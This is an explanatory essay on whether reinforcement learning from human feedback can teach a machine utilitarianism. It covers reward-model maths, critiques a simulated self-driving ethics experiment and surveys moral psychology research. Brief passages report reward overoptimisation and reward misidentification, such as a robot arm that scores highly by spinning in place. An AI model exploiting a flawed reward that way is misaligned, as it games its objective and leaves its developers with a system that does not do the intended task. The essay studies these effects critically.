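# Learning ethical decisions from human feedback: can raters' judgements teach a machine a moral theory such as utilitarianism?

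## What does it mean to teach a machine a moral theory from people's ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs. A rater, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, looks at two outputs or actions and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring function, then train the system further to produce what scores well. Researchers turned to the method for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from early control problems through text summarisation to ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made it famous. RLHF is now one part of the training that developers give a language model after its initial training on text.

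Learning from human feedback seems well suited to teaching moral behaviour, because most people can say which of two actions is worse, though hardly anyone can write out a complete account of right action. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes a 2018 claim by Jan Leike and colleagues that learning from a reward model is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided people supply enough feedback. If that is right, a developer who wanted a utilitarian machine would need only suitable raters and enough of their time. Whether it is right depends on what the reward model's scores mean, which depends on how the model learns them.

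### From a comparison to a policy

Developers start with a model that can already attempt the task. For a chatbot, that means a model that answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then show raters a prompt with two answers, or a situation with two possible actions, and each rater marks the better one. The resulting preference label records only which option the rater chose, not why they chose it or how much better they thought it was.

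To these labels developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every output or action a number. For language models this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that every option has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score, then

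P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The last form comes from dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)). It is the logistic function σ(d), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large positive gap gives close to 100%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. A score of 5 therefore has meaning only relative to another score, and doesn't show that an act is good or even permissible.

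Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each label the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the network to bring the average loss down. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. When the chosen item leads by 2.20 it falls to 0.11, and when the chosen item trails by 2.20 it rises to 2.30, so confident mistakes cost most. All this amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. There is nothing specifically moral in the procedure.

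The last step trains the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions or writes answers. The policy produces something, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Left alone, this can drag the policy a long way from sensible behaviour, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

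average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. With no other limits, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales. A score gap of 2.20 then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 9 when β is 1 and by 81 when β is 2. The raters give no further input at this stage, and training relies on the ratings they have already given. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large here.

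### What the score gap measures

Suppose raters compare saving two people with saving one, other things equal, and 90% prefer saving two. The gap d that best fits those labels satisfies σ(d) = 0.9. The odds are 9 to 1, so d = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If 95% prefer saving five people to saving one, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

Saving two people instead of one saves one extra life, and saving five instead of one saves four, but the gap is only about a third larger in the second case. On a utilitarian view it should be four times as large, because value grows in proportion to the number of people helped. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, a given benefit to five people is worth five times what it is worth to one. The gap depends on how much the raters agree. If 99% had preferred saving two to saving one, that gap would have been 4.60, well above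 the gap for four extra lives. If everyone had preferred it, no finite gap would be best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The formula also predicts the result of the comparison nobody made. Gaps of 2.94 and 2.20 imply that saving five people scores about 0.75 higher than saving two, so only about 68% of raters would choose to save the five, which seems low. If the true figure is 93%, no set of scores reproduces all three percentages, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

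*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with everyday examples. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Because both choice rates are near 100%, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same importance. The paper also notes that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair. The reward model therefore has to estimate the 90% in the example from similar cases.

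*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary comparisons do carry some information about strength of preference, because people choose more consistently when the difference between options is larger. This is plausible for some judgements. A person asked which of two weights is heavier will make more mistakes the closer the weights are, so the rate of mistakes tells us something about the difference. But moral disagreement often doesn't come from mistakes. A rater who thinks it wrong to choose by counting lives will probably give the same answer tomorrow. If a tenth of raters hold that principle firmly, the gap stays near 2.20 whether there is one extra life at stake or a thousand.

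Whitfill and Slocum also tested this with data, though not on moral judgements. For more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, five people stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. A model trained on those amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The first model should have had some advantage, since only it had trained on the kind of label used in the test. But the difference should have been much smaller if the choices had already contained information about how strong the preferences were.

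### What the theories require

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* attributes the classic version to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. In that version, an act's net total is all the good it does to everyone minus all the bad, and the act is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher net total. All three counted pleasure as good and pain as bad. Later utilitarians have replaced pleasure with satisfied desires or a longer list of goods. The total covers everyone the act affects, including strangers and, on most versions, animals. Some utilitarians use the average instead of the total, which can change which act is right only when the options differ in how many people there will be.

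The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates utilitarianism, which is concerned with total well-being rather than the number of people who benefit. The difference matters for any system based on votes. Suppose an act raises the well-being of 60 people by one unit each and lowers that of 40 others by ten units each. Most people gain, but the total falls by 340 units, so the act is wrong under utilitarianism.

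Utilitarians also disagree about whether an act should be judged by its actual or its expected results. If someone buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes, the purchase was wrong judged by its actual results but right judged by its expected results, which weigh each possible outcome by its probability beforehand. By that measure, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives) is better than a 50% chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives). A machine has to choose before it knows the results, so it could follow only the expected version. Most utilitarians treat the theory as a standard for judging acts and advise against calculating before every decision, so a machine could satisfy the theory without doing the calculations, as long as it chose the acts that the theory counts as right.

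Deontological theories hold that duties and prohibitions can make an act wrong even when it has the best results. In their familiar forms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they forbid some choices no matter how good the consequences. Philosophers usually illustrate the contrast with utilitarianism using a case called Transplant. Five patients will die without new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy patient and distributing his. If nobody will ever find out and the killing has no other consequences, classic utilitarianism requires it, while a deontological ban on killing innocent people forbids it. Most people find the utilitarian verdict abominable. Some utilitarians accept it because they think moral intuitions evolved for normal situations and this is not one, while others amend the theory.

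Transplant shows how a rater's answer differs in kind from a theory's verdict. What most people think about the surgeon is a fact about people, which a survey can establish. The utilitarian verdict follows from the theory and the details of the case, and would be the same even if nobody agreed with it. RLHF was developed on tasks where this distinction hardly arises. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer to which is better, so raters' preferences are about as good a standard as one can get. When a developer chooses a moral theory as the target, the theory provides a standard independent of the raters, and a preference label can be wrong by that standard. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labels also vary with instructions, cultural context and time pressure, which have no place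 in any moral theory. In an experiment on simulated driving in *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore kept two sets of labels, one worked out from each theory's rules and one collected from raters.

Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism both involve maximising something, but utilitarianism also specifies what to maximise, so the choice of raters matters. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that a reinforcement learner is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, because it picks whatever action promises the most reward, as a utilitarian picks whatever action promises the most good. But a system trained to maximise the number of goats in Texas would also fit Roff's description of the learner, and no utilitarian would accept its goal. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, which mentions the absurd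 theory that an act is right if it increases that number. Similarly, if raters abhor killing one patient to transplant his organs into five others, a policy that maximises a score fitted to their judgements will refuse to do it. The word "value" makes it easy to confuse reward with moral good, since in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward and in ethics it means something like a principle.

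### Three things "the ratings encode utilitarianism" could mean

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on moral comparisons and says that the ratings encode utilitarianism. The modest reading is that the score ranks acts as the theory does, so that the act with more total well-being always scores higher. A stronger reading is that the score measures well-being, so that a gap in score twice as large means a difference in well-being twice as large. The developer might instead mean that the score adds up the raters' own interests and is utilitarian because it counts each rater equally. These are separate claims, and a single case can be consistent with one and contradict another.

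A town of 100 residents has money for one project. It can pay to treat ten sick strangers abroad, who would each gain 50 units of well-being, or resurface a path in the local park, which would give each resident one unit. All the residents act as raters and are asked which project is morally better. Ninety choose the treatment.

| Project | Gain to strangers | Gain to raters | Total gain | Raters who judge it better |
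|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat ten strangers | 500 | 0 | 500 | 90 |
| Resurface the path | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The reward model scores the treatment 2.20 higher than resurfacing the path. This matches the utilitarian ranking, so the modest claim holds for this pair. But the score does not measure well-being. If the same money could treat 10,000 strangers, the difference in total well-being would rise from 400 units to 499,900, yet the gap in scores would still be 2.20 as long as the same ninety residents approved. The score also does not add up the raters' interests. The raters would gain 100 units from the path and nothing from the treatment, so a system that added up their interests would resurface the path, which is the wrong act under utilitarianism.

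A machine that ranks every outcome as utilitarianism does will pick the right option when outcomes are certain, but it can choose wrongly under risk. If the earlier rescue scores are shifted so that saving one person scores 0, saving two scores 2.20 and saving five scores 2.94. A policy must choose between saving two people for certain and an even chance of saving either five or one. The gamble saves three people on average, so expected utilitarianism favours it. But its expected score is half of 2.94, or 1.47, which is less than 2.20, so a policy that maximises expected score saves the two for certain.

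Fitting a reward model to moral comparisons combines opinions about what is right, but a formal definition makes the idea that the score adds up interests look better than it is. Halpern and colleagues define the utilitarian welfare of a response as the average, over raters, of the reward each rater assigns to it. This average is the raters' welfare if the rewards stand for how much each rater would benefit, but it is average approval if they stand for moral approval. In the town, the ninety people's approval of the treatment does not measure any benefit to them, and the average leaves out the ten strangers, who stand to gain everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the raters were using. The separation is familiar in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision.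 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats the aggregation of preferences, of welfare measures and of judgements under separate headings.

Asking raters to vote their own interests would not by itself fix this. In the earlier case, where 60 people gain one unit each and 40 lose ten, self-interested raters would split 60 to 40 in favour, and the reward model would put the act ahead by ln 1.5, or 0.41, while total well-being fell by 340 units. The comparisons show which option each person wants, but not how much more one person wants it than another does. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, two populations can produce identical percentages yet differ in welfare. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a single score that reflects a particular way of combining raters, and under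 ideal conditions its ranking matches that of the Borda count, an old voting rule.

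## What happened when a driving system was trained on ratings to be utilitarian?

Mbrice and colleagues' driving experiment, published in August 2026, directly tests whether raters' judgements can teach a machine utilitarianism. They trained a simulated car to choose between bad outcomes in imminent collisions and checked its choices against a utilitarian answer key. The car's choices matched the key less than half the time when raters' preferences supplied most of the reward, but agreement peaked at about 90% when they removed the ratings. They conclude that the raters favoured something other than utilitarianism and that the car learned it from them. That may be right, but the experiment lacks the comparison needed to show it.

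The study grew out of a student project at Stony Brook University in New York, so its small scale is unsurprising, and the authors acknowledge many of the resulting limits. In *Programming Morality*, the university's profile of the project, co-author Ammar Ali describes leading work on a model to serve as the "ethical attention head" of the team's simulation.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers prepared 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car is about to crash. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers describing the situation, in the format of CARLA, an open driving simulator. The decision system worked from these numbers, and the street scene in the paper is only an illustration. The system could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and kept the other 40 for testing.

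The theory labels came from a codebook, a written set of rules for classifying scenarios. Its utilitarian rule picks the action with the fewest casualties, which was staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. A casualty count is a crude measure of well-being because it ignores how badly each person is hurt. In an earlier driving paper, *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), the utilitarian car takes the path with the least severe injuries, which is somewhat closer to the theory.

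Two raters from a college population, neither with any background in moral philosophy, then judged pairs of options. The authors fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to their choices and trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward combined two parts:

total reward = 0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward.

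The base reward came from the simulated environment and the learned reward from the ratings. Suppose the base reward gives swerving left one point and the other actions nothing. Swerving right beats swerving left if the learned reward scores it more than 0.43 points higher, since 0.7 × 0.43 is about 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.43 means that raters choose the right swerve 61% of the time. Unless the authors rescaled the scores, a fairly mild preference among the raters could outweigh the base reward.

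On the 40 test scenarios, the policy trained this way matched the theory label 42.5% of the time. It did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct answer in half of them. According to the authors, the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm onto someone else, even when steering would have meant fewer casualties. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. When they removed the human feedback, a configuration they call direct supervision, accuracy peaked at 90.3% and the policy swerved left again.

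### What the accuracy figures measure

A score of 42.5% on 40 scenarios is 17 correct answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow on small test sets, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 17 out of 40, the 95% Wilson interval is about 28.5% to 58%. This range accounts for luck in which scenarios ended up in the test set, but not for the different results that reinforcement learning can give when the same training is repeated from a different random start.

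Some very simple policies score within that range or close to it:

| Policy | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay on course | 60 | 30% |
| Always swerve left | 100 | 50% |
| Always swerve right | 40 | 20% |
| Never swerve left, otherwise perfect | 100 | 50% |

If the test set had the same mix of answers as the full set, 20 of its 40 scenarios called for a left swerve, 12 for staying on course and 8 for a right swerve. A car that always swerved left would then have got 20 right, beating the one trained on ratings, which got 17. But the trained policy never swerved left (see the last row of the table), so it could have got at most 20 right. To reach 17, it would have had to swerve right in at least five of the eight scenarios that required it. The policy seems to have followed the theory well wherever the answer was something other than "left".

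The 90.3% is harder to interpret because it isn't a possible score on 40 scenarios, where 36 correct answers give 90% and 37 give 92.5%. It isn't possible on the 160 training scenarios or the full 200 either, where one more correct answer raises the score from 90% to 90.6% and 90.5% respectively. The paper reports it as the highest point on a training curve covering two million timesteps, so it is probably a running average over many recent decisions.

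If so, it isn't directly comparable with the 42.5%, because a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating curve. It may also have been measured on the training scenarios. If each timestep was one decision on one of those 160 scenarios, the system was shown each one about 12,500 times and could have memorised the answers. The fair comparison is with the same curve for the system trained on ratings, which levelled off near 50%. The gap between 50% and 90% is still far too large to be due to chance. Even if direct supervision had scored 36 out of 40 on the test set, its interval would run from 77% to 96%, well above the interval for the system trained on ratings. The two systems did behave differently, and that difference needs explaining.

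### What direct supervision changed

Without the human feedback, only the base reward remains, which the paper calls the environment reward signal. That term does not make clear what the signal rewarded. It may have rewarded the system for matching the theory label, in which case the system was trained on the same labels used to score it. A score near 90% would then show that the 40 numbers contain enough information to work out the utilitarian answer, which is useful to know. Or the signal may have reflected the number of casualties, so that the system had to discover for itself which action did least harm. The same score would then be a slightly stronger result. Neither result would show whether a reward model could have learned the theory from comparisons.

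Direct supervision also differs from the full method in ways other than the raters. It has no reward model, whose learned scores might be wrong on unfamiliar scenarios, and nothing competes with the base reward. Any of these changes could have brought the left swerves back. In a caption to the training curves, the authors say that the failure is "localized to the RLHF pipeline", and the comparison supports that. In the abstract they go further and blame the raters, who are only one part of the pipeline.

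The paper contradicts itself on a second point. The abstract says that the model learned the raters' preference faithfully, but the caption to another figure says that the reward model overfitted to "human preference noise", meaning that it learned accidental features of the particular labels. These explanations call for different remedies. Instructing raters better would not fix overfitting, while a better reward model would only reproduce a real bias in the raters' values more accurately.

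### Why the Kantian condition is only a partial check

The authors also trained a "Kantian" version of the car, named after Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist. Their codebook reduces his ethics to a duty to stay on course, so the correct answer is the same in all 200 scenarios. The 2022 driving paper on injury severity uses the same rule. This rule leaves out much of Kant's ethics. For example, Stony Brook University's *Automotive Ethics Glossary* (2024), from the same project, says that Kantian ethics forbids using a person as a mere means to an end, which could rule out some ways of staying on course as well as some ways of swerving.

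The Kantian car reliably learned to stay on course. Mbrice and colleagues call this a pipeline control, not a success for deontology. They say it confirms that training was stable and that an infrastructure fault did not cause the utilitarian result.

The Kantian car's perfect score shows that training ran without breaking down and could settle on an action. But a system can get every Kantian answer right while ignoring all 40 inputs. If a programming error had given each scenario the casualty counts from another, the utilitarian car could not have learned its task, but the Kantian car would still have scored 100%. A useful check on the utilitarian result needs a target that changes between scenarios.

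### Did the raters cause the failure?

The case for blaming the raters is stronger than these problems suggest. Random mistakes in the labels would not obviously produce a car that never swerves left. If raters chose correctly 90% of the time and erred at random otherwise, the best-fitting reward model would still score the correct action 2.20 points higher, the gap calculated earlier for a 90% majority. The base reward would also favour the correct action. A crude reward model trained on accurate labels should also have failed differently. If it had ignored the scenario and learned only which action won most often, it would have favoured swerving left, the correct answer in half the cases. The learned reward seems to have penalised left swerves in particular, and the raters are an obvious possible cause.

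The proposed biases don't fit the pattern very well. Omission bias should make raters reluctant to swerve in either direction, yet the car apparently swerved right when that was the utilitarian choice. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The Stony Brook glossary defines it as protecting other road users at the expense of the people in the car. But if a car with one occupant can hit a wall instead of five pedestrians, hitting the wall is also the utilitarian choice. A rater who favours self-sacrifice departs from the theory only when the sacrifice kills more people than some alternative. The paper's worked example lists pedestrian casualties for each action. If the labels counted only pedestrians, hitting the wall would count as harmless, and raters' choices would match the theory even more often.

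The paper's explanation would work if swerving left usually meant hitting bystanders and swerving right usually endangered only the car's occupants. Raters who disliked redirecting harm onto others would then have trained the reward model to score "left" lower. If the two directions were interchangeable, the same dislike should have reduced right swerves as well. Anyone with the data could test this by swapping left and right in every scenario and rating, then retraining. If the raters' objections are the cause, the retrained car should refuse to swerve right instead.

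Counting how often each rater's choice contradicted the codebook, and for which actions, would be simpler still because it requires no training. This may no longer be possible. The researchers refined their codebook until graders applied it consistently, but they didn't record an agreement statistic, and they say they should calculate one if the raw grades are recoverable. They also say that their finding concerns this particular pair of raters and that a larger group might average out individual quirks. When two people judge a comparison, the share preferring one option can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the size of any score gap especially unreliable.

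The shortage of data could itself be a cause. Three actions give three possible pairs per scenario, so if the raters compared actions within the same scenario, the 160 training scenarios contain at most 480 different comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models for chatbot answers did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the model's size. But the driving task is much simpler than judging text. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A few hundred might therefore be enough for 40 numbers and three actions, but this experiment doesn't show whether they are.

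More labels may also help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 480 to 4,800 comparisons would increase the improvement by about 17%. How far the policy may move from its starting point also limits the improvement, even when every label agrees with the true reward. Their experiments involved hundreds of candidate answers to each question, so the rule is only a rough guide for a car with three options.

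A reward model can also go badly wrong with plentiful data and no human bias. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons that a computer had generated from the true reward. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the model predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly. But the arm trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward, and the learned reward gave the failing arm's behaviour a higher score than the successful arm's. The failing arm spun rapidly in place. The reward model relied on features such as joint speed, which correlated with good performance in the training data, and removing the irrelevant features helped a great deal.

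The 40 numbers in each driving scenario could mislead a reward model in the same way if only a few of them affect the casualty count. But the robot arm had trouble partly because it drifted into situations unlike any in the training data. A car that makes one choice from three options has much less opportunity to drift, so this explanation is weaker for the car than for the arm.

Mbrice and colleagues also cite a graph on which the learned reward levels off while true utility keeps falling. They read it as a sign of overfitting to the raters' labels. Gao and colleagues saw a similar divergence without raters. They used a large reward model as the true standard, so its labels contained no errors, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When policies were trained with the smaller models, the true score rose at first and then fell. Many imperfect reward models would be expected to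 produce a graph like the one Mbrice and colleagues cite, so it isn't evidence that the raters' labels were to blame.

### The missing control

The experiment needed a third version of the car, trained on comparisons generated from the codebook. For each pair of actions that the raters judged, the program would record a preference for the one with fewer casualties. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of comparisons, the reward model, the 0.3 and 0.7 weights and PPO. If this car swerved left when it should, that would show that the raters' labels had caused the original failure. If it also failed to swerve left, the cause would be the method or the amount of data. A result in between would show how much each contributed. Each version would need several training runs, because a policy that happens to stop trying an action early in a run gets no more evidence about it.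 Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model for a while before letting the policy learn Atari games, to make this kind of permanent mistake less likely.

Christiano and colleagues included this control in 2017, comparing training on human labels, on labels computed from the true reward, and on the true reward directly. Human labels were usually somewhat less effective than computed ones, and in the game Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level. Human labels worked better than computed ones in a simulated walking task, apparently because the raters had instructions to favour robots that stood upright.

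The control can change the interpretation of a result completely. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) used 2,000 comparisons per game to train systems on Atari games, with these average scores in three of them:

| Game | True reward | Computed labels | Crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |

The Breakout figure drops from 79.9 in the first column to 33.5 in the last, but the labels computed without crowd workers did far worse. Without that middle result, a reader would probably blame the workers for the drop. Mbrice and colleagues have only the equivalent of the first and last columns.

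The control can also confirm that people are at fault. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that human feedback gave clearly worse results than computed feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes this partly to raters who tried to steer the system by rewarding behaviour they thought would help it, which misled the reward model about the goal. The explanation that Mbrice and colleagues favour is therefore plausible, and they could confirm it the same way.

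If the car trained on codebook labels behaved well, the next step would be to add errors of a known kind to the labels until the failure returned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) provide a model for this in *B-Pref*. They built simulated raters, one perfect and the others with a single flaw each, such as making a mistake 10% of the time or giving too much weight to the end of a clip. The two training methods they tested, one of which uses PPO, both often did poorly when the labels contained mistakes.

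For the driving task, a simulated rater could count casualties but add a fixed penalty for steering into a bystander. With a penalty worth two casualties, the rater would still approve of a swerve that hit one person instead of five, but not one that hit two instead of three. A bias of that size should eliminate only some of the left swerves. To eliminate all 100 through the ratings alone, the penalty would have to exceed the number of casualties avoided by swerving in every one of those scenarios. If a smaller penalty eliminated them all, the training method must have exaggerated the rater's bias.

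## Where do people's moral judgements depart from utilitarianism?

Raters could have taught the car never to swerve left only if they objected strongly to steering harm onto someone. Psychologists have measured that objection and several others that conflict with utilitarianism. They have also found that people strongly prefer saving more people over fewer, so a rater's choice depends heavily on the details of the case.

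### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested omission bias with a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. The opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending the player recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. The player's aim and the result are the same in both endings, but many participants judged recommending the dressing to be worse than keeping quiet.

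People tend to judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts across many kinds of offence, though the size of the difference varies. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* compared two versions of twelve offences, one where someone acts and one where they let it happen. Participants rated wrongness on a scale where 1 was a noise disturbance and 20 a stabbing, and they rated the omission as less wrong for eleven of the twelve. The average prison sentence they gave for euthanasia was 15 months for acting and 10 months for not acting. For buying sex, the averages were 3.3 months for acting and 0.2 months for not acting. Individual answers varied greatly.

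Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, measured the bias by asking how many deaths from a vaccine people would accept. They described a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Anyone minimising deaths would vaccinate as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants would vaccinate only if it killed far fewer than that. A parent whose limit was 5 in 10,000 would be treating a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the disease.

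People's aversion to harming others seems to be partly an aversion to the physical act itself. In *Simulating murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) had people perform pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. Participants knew the actions were harmless, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else perform them. This aversion may affect raters less, because they only compare descriptions or recordings.

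Some apparent omission bias may come from things that usually accompany inaction, such as saving effort or not noticing that there was a choice. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* removed these differences in a laboratory experiment about sharing money. Everyone had the same options, default and fixed amount of time, and acting took one click. The paper found no evidence that people were more selfish when they could be selfish by doing nothing. Sharing money is very different from making decisions about deaths, but the result is a reason not to assume that omission bias appears in every moral choice.

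### Harm as a means and harm by force

Trolley problems hold the number of deaths fixed and vary how the deaths happen. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people judged three versions. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man intervenes in a way that kills one person. The table shows the average percentage across countries for each version and the score gap that a Bradley-Terry reward model would fit to it.

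| Case | How the one person dies | Share who would sacrifice one | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The man diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker stands | 81% | 1.45 |
| Loop | The man diverts it onto a track where one worker's body stops it | 72% | 0.94 |
| Footbridge | The man pushes a large man off a bridge to stop it | 51% | 0.04 |

If nothing else is at stake, the three cases are equivalent under utilitarianism, because in each one person dies instead of five. But participants' support for sacrificing the one person differed between the cases, in the same order in all 42 countries. Support fell by 9 percentage points when the death became the means of saving the five, and by another 21 when the man had to use his own hands. The 9-point drop may understate how much people mind using someone as a means, since many find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case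 is intended.

These figures can also be read as evidence for utilitarian judgement, since about half endorsed the sacrifice even in the footbridge case. The sample was self-selected, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of it were young, college-educated men. But they cite data showing that acceptance in footbridge-type cases has risen over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian solutions in a very different population, horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

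What people endorse may depend partly on how they want to appear. Earlier research, mostly in Western countries, found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others. Awad and colleagues found less support for sacrifice in countries where people have few opportunities to form new relationships, and so more to lose by alienating their friends. Across 23 countries, the correlation between these opportunities and support for sacrifice was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge. They leave open whether social pressure changes what people believe or only what they are willing to express. The difference could matter for anonymous raters, who would not face disapproval for their answers.

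Trolley problems also have a design flaw, which *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* discusses. In the standard cases the utilitarian choice always requires action, so someone who refuses might be rejecting utilitarianism or might just dislike intervening (omission bias). To tell which, researchers need cases where doing nothing saves more people. In the driving experiment, raters with omission bias should have agreed with utilitarianism in nearly every scenario where it favored staying on course.

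### Self, family and self-sacrifice

Utilitarianism gives a person's own life, and their child's, the same weight as a stranger's. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that people accept something like this in principle. In one of its surveys, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, although participants thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, they would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first.

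Their partiality therefore appeared mainly when they were asked about their own purchase. A developer may see little of it when asking raters which action is more ethical, but a lot when asking which car they would want.

People also seem to admire those who sacrifice themselves. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, changed the footbridge case so that the bystander could jump instead of pushing someone else. Participants approved of jumping more than pushing, although one person dies and five survive either way. Mbrice and colleagues think raters in their driving experiment similarly responded to "perceived heroism".

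Heroism is a doubtful explanation for the driving result, unless the raters imagined themselves at the wheel. A car that drives its passenger into a wall isn't sacrificing itself, and the passenger may not have agreed to be sacrificed. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked about sacrificing a passenger to save a single pedestrian, only 23% approved, though approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. If people simply admired a car for sacrificing its occupants, many more should have approved in the one-for-one case, where utilitarianism has no preference.

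### Large numbers of victims

The value people put on saving lives often rises much more slowly than the number saved, and can depend instead on the proportion of people at risk who are saved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The first answer implies paying about $1,100 per life and the second $100, whereas a utilitarian would value each life equally.

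A rater with this habit could still choose correctly between saving one person and saving five. But they could err when choosing between saving a large share of a small group and a small share of a large one, because the option that saves the larger share may save fewer people.

### How strong is the preference for saving more people?

The largest body of evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the car would kill one group if it stayed on course and a different group if it swerved. The researchers varied nine factors at once, including the number of characters, their ages and whether they were crossing legally, so that they could estimate how much each factor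 changed a group's chance of being spared.

Sparing more characters was among the three strongest preferences, with an effect of roughly 0.5. Sparing the young over the elderly had an effect of 0.49, and the preference for inaction had an effect of only 0.06. Each effect is the difference between two probabilities. Since one group is always spared and the other killed, an effect of 0.5 means that people spared the larger group about 75% of the time and the smaller group about 25%. An effect of 0.06 means that they stayed on course 53% of the time and swerved 47%.

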